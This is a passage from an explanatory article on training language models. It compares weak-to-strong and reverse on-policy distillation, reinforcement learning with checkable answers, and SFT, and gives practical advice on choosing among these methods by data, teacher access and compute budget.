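The larger student scored just below its teacher in mathematics when trained with ordinary on-policy distillation. W2S-OPD transfers only the change that reinforcement learning made in the smaller model, and a student trained this way outscored its teacher in mathematics but not in programming.

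W2S-OPD also worked to some extent without any model stronger than the student. It used the difference between two ordinary Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion weights, which scored 14.9 and 1.7 in mathematics. The student's mathematics score rose from 17.0 to 23.0, but its programming score rose by only 1.2 points.

Small students can also surpass large teachers. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) tested a student with 0.6 billion weights on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Ordinary on-policy distillation collapsed midway, and the student never reached its 8-billion-weight teacher's score of 64.5%. With a modified method, on-policy reverse distillation, the student eventually exceeded that score. This is one narrow kind of puzzle, so the student did not become the better model overall.

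Merging specialists into one student is a more modest way to surpass a teacher. The student can be more useful than any single specialist even if it doesn't outperform any of them in their own fields.

In reinforcement learning with exact checks, no teacher limits the student, but the student has to find correct answers by itself. If it solves a problem in 10% of attempts, a group of eight rollouts has a 57% chance of containing at least one success. At a 1% success rate, that chance falls to 8%, so most groups contain no correct answer for the student to learn from. A teacher can therefore be valuable even when the developer hopes to surpass it, because SFT or distillation can raise the student's success rate enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further.

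### Choosing a method

If a developer has enough good examples written by people, plain SFT is the simplest place to start, and it avoids a second model's errors and hidden traits. Without such examples, the developer can collect text from several teachers, train a small student on each set and compare the results. If SFT damages older skills, a lower learning rate or a mixture of old and new data may be enough to preserve them. If neither works, an earlier version of the student can serve as a teacher to restore the lost skills.

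If the teacher's probabilities are available, on-policy distillation is the natural next step, provided the teacher is compatible and can do something the student cannot. It is most attractive when the teacher already exists or will be used to train several students. If the teacher returns only text, the options are more SFT, a judge, or a method such as ROPD. Sharma and colleagues' results support trying more SFT first.

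Reinforcement learning suits tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics and programming, especially when no available teacher is good enough. The student should already be able to solve a reasonable share of the problems before training begins. When answers cannot be checked exactly, a judge can still help, but the developer needs an independent measure of quality and should be ready to stop training early.

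SFT on existing text with LoRA suits a small budget, as does on-policy distillation if a suitable teacher is available. Reinforcement learning needs many more rollouts, and a reasoning judge adds to the compute needed for each one. A hypernetwork makes sense only for a developer who needs thousands of separate updates to one model and can accept some loss of accuracy. For a few updates, ordinary fine-tuning takes less compute and is easier to check.
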